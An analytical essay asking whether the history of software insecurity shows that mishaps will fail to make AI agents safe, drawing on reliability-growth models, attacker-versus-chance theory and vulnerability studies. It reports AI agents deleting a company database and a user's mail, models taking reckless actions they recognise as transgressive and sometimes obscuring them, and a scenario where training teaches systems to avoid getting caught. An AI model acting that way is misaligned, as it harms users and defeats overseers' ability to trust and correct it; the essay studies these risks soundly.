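# Software insecurity, software reliability and accidents by AI agents

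## The argument from insecure software, and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer or calling other services. A chatbot leaves a person to act on its advice, but an agent acts directly. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of the open-source agent software OpenClaw, points out that an agent's small conceptual mistake can therefore become an irreversible change to a computer system. Some of these mistakes have already been expensive, as when a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. Will costly small mishaps like this lead companies to fix their agents before one causes a catastrophe?

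Some people doubt it, and computer security is the history they point to. Companies have lost customer records and money to break-ins for decades. Every loss gave somebody a reason to build better software, and software is still insecure. No single text sets this reasoning out in full. Its parts lie scattered among several writers, and a reconstruction of the whole looks like this:

1. Software has stayed insecure through decades of costly incidents.
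2. Mishaps by AI agents are like software insecurity in the respects that matter.
3. So costly small mishaps will not be enough to make AI agents safe before a catastrophic one happens.

The main objection is to premise 2. Security fails when an attacker finds a weak point in a program and uses it, and when the owner repairs that point, the attacker looks for another. No attacker is involved when an agent wipes a database while trying to finish its work. The agent's accident may have more in common with an ordinary bug, and companies do repair ordinary bugs. On this view, the history of break-ins is the wrong evidence to use for accidents by agents.

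The phrase "in the respects that matter" refers to whichever respects explain why all those losses failed to produce secure software. If the explanation is that attackers adapt to each repair, the objection succeeds. If it is instead that companies can leave the cost of a breach to their customers, or that shipping early and repairing later is profitable, premise 2 could largely survive the objection, because neither explanation requires an attacker. The conclusion is only that mishaps alone would not make agents safe, which leaves open that regulation, liability or better research could.

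### The terms

Both sides of the dispute lean on words that have looser senses in everyday speech.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | An AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools | A coding assistant that edits files and runs the tests itself |
| Accident | Harm that nobody intended and no opponent brought about | An agent that should free up disk space erases the only copy of a year's invoices |
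| Attack | Harm that an opponent deliberately brings about by looking for weaknesses and using them | A thief finds a flaw in a shop's login page and copies the card numbers |
| Reckless action | An agent's harmful step in pursuit of its assigned task that ignores an obvious or stated safety limit | An agent with orders to leave the live database alone resets it to make a test pass |
| Bug | A defect in software that makes it misbehave when certain conditions occur | A calendar program crashes every 29 February |
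| Vulnerability | A defect that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids | A web form runs whatever code a stranger types into it |
| Reliability | How seldom a system fails in ordinary use, with no one trying to make it fail | A payroll program pays everyone correctly for ten years |
| Security | How well a system withstands people who are trying to make it fail | The same payroll program holds out while hired testers spend a month trying to break in |
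| Failure rate | The expected number of failures per hour or per run | One failure in 10,000 runs, or 0.0001 per run |
| Usage profile | The mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in ordinary use | A cash machine handles mostly small withdrawals and the occasional foreign card |
| Reliability growth | The fall in a system's failure rate as people see failures and repair their causes | A new program fails daily in its first month and yearly by its third year |
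| Reference class | The group of past cases from which one estimates how a new case will go | A planner estimates the cost of a bridge from what the last fifty bridges cost |

"Mishap" is an everyday word for a small accident. Engineers sometimes use it more broadly. For example, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines a mishap as any event or series of events that results in harm, which would include attacks. In the numbered argument, the word has its everyday sense.

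"Reckless" needs more care, because a reckless person sees a risk and goes ahead anyway. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has adopted the word in its system cards, the reports it publishes on each model's abilities and risks. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* applies it to excessive measures that the model took when attempting a difficult task from a user. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in the service of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. If this finding holds up, a reckless action differs from an ordinary bug in at least one respect, since a calendar program that crashes on 29 February contains no rule against crashing. But Anthropic is reporting on its own model,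 and "aware" is a strong word for something that researchers infer from a model's internals.

### Who holds which part

A security practitioner who writes as elspood, and who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, strongly defends the first premise in *Security Mindset* (2022). Elspood guesses that at most a few non-trivial programs could go a year with a million-dollar bounty on their flaws without a payout. The post then argues that because the field still cannot produce secure software after decades of practice on simple web applications, it should not expect superhuman AI, a much harder problem, to turn out well by default.

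Two of elspood's explanations for the failure differ in whether they depend on an intruder who tries something new. The first does. One client received the same finding in every annual test because its developers blocked only the particular string of text that elspood had used to get in. They left the underlying flaw alone, so another string worked the next year. The second explanation is about incentives. TJX, an American retailer, suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price quickly recovered. elspood argues that the company has little reason to change because consumers bear most of the damage from a breach. The harm from an agent's accident could fall on outsiders in the same way.

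elspood also supplies a reason not to overstate premise 1. For roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities elspood did find solutions that work at scale, by making it impossible for a developer to introduce the flaw in the first place. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, vanished from web applications once developers no longer handled memory directly. The defensible premise, then, is that software as a whole is still insecure, and it is compatible with whole families of flaws having gone away.

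*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, March 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is the bluntest source for the claim that institutions respond badly to new threats. It argues that most stories of AI disaster, in which a brilliant machine faces a fairly competent civilisation, overestimate that competence, and it lists real episodes as evidence. In one, the head of alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs gave an OpenClaw agent access to her inbox. The agent started deleting her mail, and she could not stop it until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. In another, a bug at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward signal in a training run, which drove the model towards the most sexually explicit text possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. The paper extrapolates from these episodes to a world in which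 people ignore or play down early warnings, including deaths, and companies leave out safety techniques that would add 2% to their costs.

I find the episodes believable, but I have trouble drawing the conclusion from them, because they show people being careless before a mishap and the third step of the argument is about what people do afterwards.

 

The clearest bad response on the list comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his time at OpenAI. He says that after a major security incident he wrote a memo calling the company's defences against theft by foreign actors egregiously insufficient, and that the human-resources department then gave him a warning. Because this case is about security, it is not evidence that organisations respond to accidents the same way. One commenter on the post hoped instead for a near-miss with severe damage that makes organisations much more careful.

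In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a less obvious failure, in which companies do react. In his scenario early commercial AI systems misbehave, their makers penalise the misbehaviour in training, and the incidents become rarer. Some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. But the training has actually taught the later, more capable systems to avoid getting caught, so the fall in incidents reassures people who ought to worry. A reader objected that most failures, such as a crashed website, are easy to notice. The reader has a point about accidents, since people soon notice a missing database. But Karnofsky had already described a second mechanism, in answer to an earlier suggestion that developers keep the making of plans separate from carrying them out. While AI systems are unreliable, independent checks are worthwhile because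 the results are useless without them. As the systems improve, the temptation to skimp on checks grows. That could happen even with an agent that hides nothing and merely fails less often.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, also worries about complacency. *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way organisations get used to breaking safety rules when nothing bad follows. Willison admits that he does this himself. He runs coding agents with nearly unlimited rights on his computer, the computer survives, and he concludes that it's fine. He expects this to end in a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. This supports the third step of the argument less than it seems to, because Willison worries that nobody will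 care without headline-grabbing harm, which suggests that they might care once the harm arrives. Also, the worst case he describes is a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, which somebody would have to write.

Premise 2 has defenders too, but they mostly defend it for a different kind of AI. *AI safety mindset* compares the two fields because security engineers face intelligent adversaries, while AI safety researchers face systems that may be smarter than their designers and may find unforeseen ways to optimise their objectives. A coding agent can reset the wrong database without outwitting anyone. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), rejects the comparison even for more capable systems. He argues that training an AI model does not involve adversaries to the extent that computer security does, although a finished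 model may meet hostile users. His argument concerns how hard it is to give an AI good values. It applies to reckless agents only in part, because an agent with no adversary can still fail for other reasons.

### Safety and security

Engineers already use the words "safety" and "security" for a distinction close to the one in this dispute. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, which argues against translating both words into Chinese as *anquan*, cites a short formulation from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems. Safety concerns the harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that the surroundings may do to the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. Both kinds of harm can occur in one event, as when a network attack disables a train's brakes and the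 train then injures its passengers. Zhao acknowledges that the formulation is not a complete definition.

A second way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob recalculates the checksum from the message he received, and a mismatch reveals an error. But if an attacker, Eve, changes the message and attaches a matching checksum, Bob detects no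 error. To guard against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which can only be calculated with a secret key *k* that she and Bob share.

The checksum is no worse engineered than the code. It works against noise because noise, unlike an attack, isn't designed to get past it. The security writer Bruce Schneier draws this contrast between random faults and malicious ones.

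The two ways of drawing the line usually agree, but they can differ for agents. Suppose an agent deletes its own company's database by mistake. This is plainly a safety case if judged by intent. If judged by direction, the answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the agent, it has harmed its surroundings, but if the system is the company's whole computer network, the harm stayed inside it. Intent is the more useful test here because the objection to premise 2 depends on whether an opponent exists, so the table defines accident and attack by intent. This doesn't settle the objection, because Lin and colleagues place software bugs and misaligned objectives together on the safety side, and the two sides dispute whether an agent's recklessness can be fixed as readily as a software bug.

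Reliability is related to safety and security but distinct from both. An agent that gives up on half its tasks is unreliable but may never hurt anyone, while one that completes 9,999 tasks out of 10,000 may destroy something irreplaceable in the remaining one. The terms "safety" and "security" are also used in different ways. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses "safety" as the umbrella term for unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A company's claim that its agent is "safe" may therefore or may not cover attacks.

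### What counts as catastrophic

In this argument, a catastrophic accident is one that kills many people or knocks out something a whole region depends on, such as its electricity. It does not have to threaten human survival, and the agent that causes it may have no goal beyond finishing its task.

Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, invented several such cases as illustrations for policymakers. In one, a chemical plant relies on a machine-learning system to judge when its exhaust vents can safely stay open. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the system keeps reporting that all is well, and an unscheduled production run sends a cloud of chlorine gas towards the city. In another, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally feeds simulated data into a public channel. A utility's software interprets the data as a huge surplus of power and shuts down several large plants, blacking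 out the region.

Arnold and Toner continue the blackout story with the utility adding a step that discards obviously wrong data. A few months after the new version goes into service, a heat wave drives prices up, and the software shifts production among the plants to earn as much as possible. Dozens of turbines fail because the software was not programmed to account for wear and tear. This accident had a different cause from the first, which the company had fixed. The argument's conclusion is true only if companies learn from each mishap and still don't learn enough. The story illustrates this, but it is fiction, so it is not evidence of how often it happens.

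None of these systems seeks power, in the sense of gathering resources or influence for its own ends or resisting attempts to switch it off. According to their developers, the reckless agents of 2026 do not appear to either. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that Mythos Preview's troubling behaviour came from attempts to solve the user's task by unwanted means, not from an unrelated hidden goal. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports flagged behaviour, again in pursuit of the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored. That could still mean nearly a hundred cases per million completions, and monitoring may miss others. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview also seemed to obscure what they had done, which makes it harder to group these accidents with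 the crashed calendar. An agent that went further and planned against the people overseeing it would be an opponent in its own right, and the objection to premise 2 would no longer apply to it.

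## How an attacker differs from chance

Alice's checksum, which catches noise but not Eve, illustrates a general difference between chance and an attacker. Anderson and Needham (1995) describe this difference in *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper on cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of encrypted messages by which two machines, such as a cash machine and a bank's server, establish whom they are dealing with. A typical protocol has only two to five messages, but researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after their publication. Anderson and Needham attribute the difficulty to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. A network under such a person's control amounts to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this Satan's computer, and they call the ordinary unreliable kind Murphy's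 computer, after the proverb that anything that can go wrong will.

In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working at night, while its central computers were busy. The bank wrote each customer's PIN on the card's magnetic strip in encrypted form and gave the machines the key so that they could check it. But nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and emptied the other account. Honest customers could have used the system for years without revealing the flaw. Random damage to a strip would have exposed it only by turning one valid account number into another and leaving everything else readable.

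A protocol that Needham helped design, published in 1978, had a subtler flaw. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice sends Bob's number back, which convinces him that she is there. If Alice opens such an exchange with Charlie, who is dishonest, he can re-encrypt her first message for Bob and send it on. Charlie can't read Bob's reply, but he passes it to Alice, who thinks it is Charlie's and sends Bob's number back to Charlie. He forwards the number, and Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two grandmasters at postal chess by relaying each one's moves to the other. The fix is to put the parties' names inside the messages. Nobody noticed the flaw for seventeen years, and honest use would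 never have exposed it, because the protocol works whenever everyone is honest.

Bruce Schneier's *Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999) describes how programmers try a piece of software, fix what fails and try again. This method copes with random faults, since a trial has a fair chance of triggering any fault that ordinary use will trigger. It copes badly with an adversary who forces faults at the worst time and in the worst way. For example, the maker of an encrypted telephone can place calls on it, and can try and fail to eavesdrop, without learning whether the phone is secure. Schneier's foreword to Anderson's 2001 textbook, *Security Engineering*, is more hopeful about random faults, and mentions many critical applications that engineers have designed to withstand them.

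### The bugs that testing leaves behind

A simple model puts numbers on the contrast. Suppose a program contains many bugs, and in ordinary use bug i causes rᵢ failures per hour on average. Somebody repairs each bug the first time it causes a failure, without introducing new ones. The chance that bug i is still there after t hours of testing is then exp(−rᵢt), a quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, and quickly if the bug is frequent. The expected failure rate after t hours is the sum over all the bugs:

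failure rate after t hours = Σ rᵢ exp(−rᵢt)

Suppose a program has 100 frequent bugs that each cause a failure once in 1,000 hours, and a million rare bugs that each cause a failure once in a billion hours. Its makers test it for 10,000 hours under realistic conditions.

| | 100 frequent bugs | 1,000,000 rare bugs | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour before testing | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
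| Failures per hour after 10,000 hours | 0.0000045 | 0.00099999 | 0.0010045 |
| Expected number of bugs left | 0.0045 | 999,990 | about 999,990 |
| Mean time between failures before testing | 10 hours | 1,000 hours | about 10 hours |
| Mean time between failures after testing | about 220,000 hours | 1,000 hours | about 1,000 hours |

Suppose a program has 100 frequent bugs and 1,000,000 rare ones. Its makers can make it a hundred times more reliable for users by repairing about 110 bugs, most likely all the frequent ones and ten of the rare ones. An attacker who can use a rare bug as easily as a frequent one still has nearly all the original bugs to choose from.

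The example exaggerates the gap between frequent and rare bugs. Its two groups have rates a million-fold apart, so once the frequent bugs have gone, the failure rate hardly changes until testing has run for hundreds of millions of hours. Real programs also have bugs at many rates in between. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) uses the same sum and gives a proof, borrowed from statistical physics, that the failure rate of a large program settles near k/t over a wide range of testing times t, where k is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. The proof assumes random testing and perfect repairs. Intuitively, by time t testing has removed nearly all the bugs with rates far above 1/t, and those with rates far below 1/t rarely cause a failure, so most failures come from bugs with rates near 1/t.

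Under this law, the mean time between failures is t/k, so ten times as much testing makes a program ten times as reliable. But the extra testing removes only k × ln 10 bugs, or about 2.3k, however much testing came before. With k = 100, increasing testing from 10,000 to 100,000 hours raises the mean time between failures from 100 hours to 1,000 and removes about 230 bugs. The next tenfold increase takes another 900,000 hours and removes about 230 more. Testing therefore still helps the user more than it hinders the attacker in this more realistic version.

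The rates in the model depend on the usage profile as much as on the bugs, and an attacker can choose a different profile. Once he knows which input triggers a bug, he can supply it as often as he likes. Suppose that one of the million rare bugs would erase a shop's customer records, at a cost of $1 million. Chance triggers it about once in 114,000 years of continuous running, so the expected loss is about $9 a year. An attacker who has found the bug can cause the full $1 million loss on the busiest day before Christmas, and would prefer this bug to thousands of harmless ones.

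The objection to premise 2 is that an agent's accidents come from the usage profile, not from someone like the shop's attacker. If so, owners who repair what goes wrong should soon be rid of the common accidents. But in the model, ten thousand hours of mishaps and repairs leave a rare catastrophic fault in place, just as they leave a rare vulnerability. The owner is protected because no one is looking for the fault, so it is rarely triggered.

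That protection weakens as the number of copies grows. A million copies running around the clock accumulate a billion hours in six weeks, enough for chance to trigger about 63% of the rare bugs in at least one copy. If users reported every failure and the makers repaired every cause, the attacker's stock of bugs would shrink too, but the makers would have more than 600,000 repairs to make in six weeks. Anderson mentions a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems which found that the company typically repaired a bug the eighth time customers reported it. Flaws like the one in Needham's protocol never cause failures under honest use, so honest users would never report them.

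### One bug is enough

An attacker who tried inputs at random would meet his first failure after about 1,000 hours, the same mean time between failures as for any other user of the tested program. When a user complains about a failure, the makers repair the bug. The attacker needs only one bug, and he can go on using it because he doesn't report it.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with an example. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into the British Army's computer to get a list of informers. Brian works for the army and has to find the bugs before Paddy does. The software is a large product such as Windows 2000, and the paper assumes for simplicity that it has a million bugs, each with a mean time between failures of a billion hours. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of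 PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

According to Anderson, after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian 100,000, so the probability that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%. The figure for Paddy fits the model, because a million bugs that each cause one failure in a billion hours together cause one failure in a thousand hours. But Brian's figures are ten times too high. His 10 million hours of testing are a hundredth of the average time a bug takes to cause a failure, so he has found 1 − exp(−0.01) of the bugs, which is just under 1%, or about 9,950. He would need 100 million hours a year for Anderson's figures to be roughly right.

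Anderson also writes that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years. Under the model, the probability is 9.5%, and even ten times the effort would raise it only to 63%. After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and Brian can expect to know one of them. Brian would need 693 million hours, or 69 years, to have a 50% chance of finding any particular bug.

These slips all make the defender look better off, so the corrected numbers support Anderson's conclusion more strongly than the printed ones. In the 2002 paper he restated the example with consistent figures. A system with the same million bugs fails once in 1,000 hours, and a defender who spends a million hours has very little chance (0.1% under the model) of finding the bug that the attacker finds.

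The more serious weakness is the assumption that all the bugs are equally hard to find. This favors Paddy, because he and Brian are then very unlikely to find the same one. If Paddy's bug caused a failure every million hours, Brian would have found it within the year with a probability above 99.99%. Paddy's advantage therefore depends on a large supply of rare bugs that he can use. Researchers have tried to measure whether real programs have such a supply by studying how people find vulnerabilities over time.

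Anderson considers three possibilities that could help Brian. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred volunteers or has to trade information with other attackers. That makes the attack harder, but Brian still needs far more effort than Paddy's group. A single fix might also remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into code a machine can run) makes a whole class of memory errors impossible. The disappearance of buffer overflows from web applications, which Elspood observed, is an example. Finally, the makers could keep the part of the system that security depends on small enough that they can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that platform companies would do this soon, since it would make work harder for the developers they want to attract.

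Keeping source code secret helps less than one might think. In the 2002 paper Anderson supposes that secrecy makes every bug, say, a hundred times harder to find, which slows the attacker's search by that factor. But if the defender also had to test without the source code, his past testing was only a hundredth as effective, and more of the easier bugs remain. Under the k/t law the two effects cancel out. Anderson takes this to mean that openness favours neither side in an ideal case, and that the interesting cases are those where something breaks the symmetry. For example, an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to look everywhere.

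Some people who find a security flaw also have a reason to keep it secret. In a 2001 paper, Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows 2000. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans. Keeping it secret would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and the agency would get credit for those operations. A customer whose payroll program crashes has no such reason to hide the fault from the manufacturer.

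### How attackers respond to defences

In these calculations, Paddy ignores what Brian does. He doesn't need to consider it, but a real attacker often would. In the failure-rate model, fixing a bug lowers the failure rate by that bug's rᵢ and leaves the other rates unchanged. Against an attacker the rates are linked, because an attacker whose usual way in is closed has a reason to try another. When European banks replaced magnetic strips with chips on their cards in the late 2000s, criminals cloned the cards as magnetic-strip cards and used them in American cash machines, which still accepted strips. Fraud against European cards rose for several years.

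A levee does not make a hurricane stronger or send it to another city, but defences can change what an attacker does. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to study how governments should divide their money between the two threats. In its model, the probability of damage from a disaster depends only on the defender's spending, while the probability of damage from an attack also depends on the attacker's effort. The attacker weighs the damage he could do against the effort required, so more defence can make him try harder, to compensate for his lower chances, or less hard, because the attack is no longer worth the effort.

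A formula that meets their assumptions shows both responses. The probability of damage is a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending, and a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker in the same units. His optimal effort is then 10√d − d until d reaches 100, when he gives up. The comparison is a storm with a fixed force of 16.

| Defender's spending | Attacker's best effort | Probability of damage from the attacker | Probability of damage from the storm |
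|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 39% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 14% |

In Zhuang and Bier's model, moderate spending on defense achieves less against an attacker than against a storm, because the attacker responds by trying harder. High spending achieves more against the attacker, because it can deter him altogether. Zhuang and Bier offer the model for qualitative insight only. It assumes that both sides know each other's values and costs, which real defenders rarely do.

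When there are several targets, the attacker can also switch between them. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticises the use of probabilistic risk assessment against terrorists. This method was developed for engineered systems and estimates how likely each possible failure is and how much damage it would do. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking could avoid the top two, because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail, and choose the third. The ranking becomes wrong as soon as the defender acts on it, and so would a better ranking made by the same method.

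Even when the defender's estimates stay secret, the attacker may learn something that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Defending against both is better than the obvious choice of defending only against B if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Such an attacker chooses B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 for the times when he switches to A and succeeds, or 576,000 in total.

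Brown and Cox reply to Ezell and colleagues, who claimed that probabilities for terrorism depend on the analyst's knowledge in the same way as probabilities for natural or engineered systems. The claim is defensible as a point about probability, since an analyst can hold a degree of belief about anything, including a terrorist's next move. But an estimate of what a terrorist will do may stop being true once somebody uses it, while a pump behaves the same whether or not anyone has published its estimated failure rate. Brown and Cox accept that one can model what an attacker may learn, but object that the standard method leaves this out.

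Some defences reduce crime instead of moving it elsewhere. *Information Security Economics* describes a 1997 study by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, a system against car theft. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell steeply because the trade in stolen cars had become too risky, and owners without the device benefited too. A defender may thus do better or worse against an adaptive opponent than against chance, and either way, past losses are a poor guide to how well the next defence will work.

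### Effort in place of hours

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes measuring exposure to an attacker by effort instead of hours of use. It keeps as much of software reliability theory as it can, with a security breach in place of a failure and the population of attackers as part of the usage profile, but it does not keep time as the measure. A system that nobody attacks may run forever without a breach. An attacker may spend months practising on another copy of the system while the owner's machine logs nothing. Another may offer an employee a bribe, which takes a moment and whose chance of success depends on its size.

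The quantity to estimate is R(e), the probability that a system withstands an attack of effort e, where effort covers money, time, skill and experience. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach in the next year needs to know how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will spend in that year. The first is mostly a property of the system, but the second depends on other people's intentions and can change suddenly if the system starts to hold something worth stealing.

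For a system without attackers, the simplest assumption in reliability theory is a constant failure rate, so a failure in the next hour is as likely after a month without one as after a day. Littlewood and colleagues give reasons why a constant rate may not hold for an attacker's effort. An attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so the return on further effort should fall. But he also learns from failure. Somebody who guesses four-digit PINs without repeating any has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first guess, and after 9,000 wrong guesses the chance is 1 in 1,000. He could even sell his list of wrong guesses. The two tendencies might roughly cancel out, or the attacker might never breach the system, however much effort he puts in. Littlewood and colleagues leave this to experiment. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed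 with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never offers a fixed usage profile. Attackers abandon methods that have failed and invent others that neither they nor the system's owner had first imagined, so the probability of some inputs rises from zero. Even a perfect record of past attacks would therefore describe the wrong mix of inputs, which is a further problem beyond that of rare bugs. But they are not sure this difference is decisive, because the owner of an ordinary system also meets inputs that he could have anticipated but didn't, and the two experiences look much alike to him. In a footnote, they even wonder whether people or nature can be more perverse.

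### Hard cases

Some security breaches happen by chance, with no attacker. For example, an online shop might put the order number in the web address of each invoice and not check who is requesting it. A customer who mistypes a digit then sees a stranger's invoice. Littlewood and colleagues call such breaches accidental and say that ordinary reliability methods can handle them. The defect has a low failure rate while only mistyped addresses trigger it, and a much higher one after somebody writes a script that runs through every order number and copies the invoices. Chance and attack therefore differ in what triggers a defect, and the same defect can be triggered by either. The example also counts against Schneier's claim that no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw, because ordinary use uncovers this one. If the customer complains, the shop can repair the defect before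 anyone writes the script.

An attacker can also plant a fault that someone else later triggers unknowingly. Suppose a disgruntled programmer hides a routine in the payroll system that erases the files when his name disappears from the staff list. Months after he leaves, a clerk deletes his record as part of her job, and the files are erased. The clerk meant no harm, but this is an attack because the programmer chose the fault and made sure that ordinary use would trigger it. Littlewood and colleagues also treat it as a security problem, and note that measuring hours of use makes no sense here because the programmer spent his effort before the system went into service.

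A worm that picks its victims at random is harder to classify, because its author chooses the vulnerability but leaves the choice of machines to chance. For the owner of any one machine, its arrival is like a random event. The worm doesn't adapt to repairs, so once the owner has fixed the vulnerability, that version fails every time. But it carries the exact input that triggers the vulnerability, which ordinary use might not have produced in a thousand years. The owner therefore cannot infer from years of trouble-free running that the worm will do no harm, although he can estimate how soon it will arrive from how many machines it has already infected. The worm adapts only when its author or an imitator writes a new version. Its effects can also go beyond what the author intended. The Morris worm of 1988, for example, copied itself much faster than its author had expected.

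Chance failures can also be hard to predict from tests. The calendar program that crashes every 29 February could pass three years of tests, over 26,000 hours, and then every copy in the world would fail on the same morning. The model fails here because it assumes that the tests cover the same mix of conditions as later use. Even without an attacker, a fault can stay hidden until a rare condition triggers it everywhere at once, and when that condition is something like a heat wave or a surge in demand, the failure may well come at the worst time. A single failure of Murphy's computer can therefore do almost as much damage as one of Satan's. The two still differ after the repair, because once the programmer has corrected the rule for leap years, nobody starts looking for another date on which the calendar will crash.

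## Which causes of software insecurity depend on attackers

The first premise of the argument is that software has stayed insecure through decades of costly incidents, which is easy to illustrate but hard to measure. In 1988 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, asked for a plan to make the country's computing more trustworthy by the end of the century, and the National Research Council responded with *Computers at Risk* (1991). Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* reports that a single public database, ICAT, added 1,307 vulnerabilities in 2002, after that deadline had passed.

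Counts of known vulnerabilities depend on how hard people look for them. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) follows OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web relies on, after the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read a server's memory. By the end of 2016 the developers were making three times as many changes a month, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, so OpenSSL's record looked worse even though the software was improving. The paper concludes that a short list of known vulnerabilities may only mean that few people have searched. OpenSSL is also a clear case of an incident that made a product safer, so the history of security gives some grounds for optimism.

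A fairer test is to take one release of a program, ignore the code that developers add later, and check whether people find flaws in that release more and more slowly. The rate of discovery should fall if the release began with a limited number of flaws and the repairs work.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

In a study first presented in 2004, Rescorla took the May 2003 edition of ICAT and kept the programs with at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities. He dated each vulnerability by the release of the earliest version it affected, which left 1,391 with usable dates. He then fitted a standard reliability model, in which the rate of discovery after time t is N × b × exp(−bt). N is the number of vulnerabilities at release, and b is the rate at which people find each one. This is the failure-rate model with the same rate for every bug.

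He examined four releases: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Fitted trends showed no significant fall in discoveries for any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall. When he pooled all the data and ignored biases that exaggerate any decline, he estimated that vulnerabilities had a half-life of about 2.5 years.

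Ordinary reliability growth would have produced a steep fall at the start. Rescorla gives the usual explanation for the difference, which is that ordinary bugs often cause obvious failures in normal operation, while people have to look for most vulnerabilities. His curve for the pooled data gives vulnerabilities an average life of about four years. An earlier study he cites found 1.8 years for bugs of all kinds in the Linux and BSD kernels, though the samples differ too much for an exact comparison. His evidence for a constant supply is weak because, with 39 to 111 flaws per release, noise could hide a modest decline. He claims only that the data cannot rule out a constant rate.

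Ozment and Schechter thought ICAT was too imprecise about when flaws had entered the code. For *Milk or Wine* (2006), they dated each flaw by hand, using old source code from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which was statistically significant. Half of these old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

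Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only Musa's logarithmic model predicted the data acceptably. Over long periods it has the same form as Anderson's k/t law. Under this model, reports of old flaws slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end. The percentage is less trustworthy than the slowdown, because the fitted curve predicts about 50 more discoveries over the next seven and a half years, but only 42 flaws would remain if the 87 already found were 67.6% of the total.

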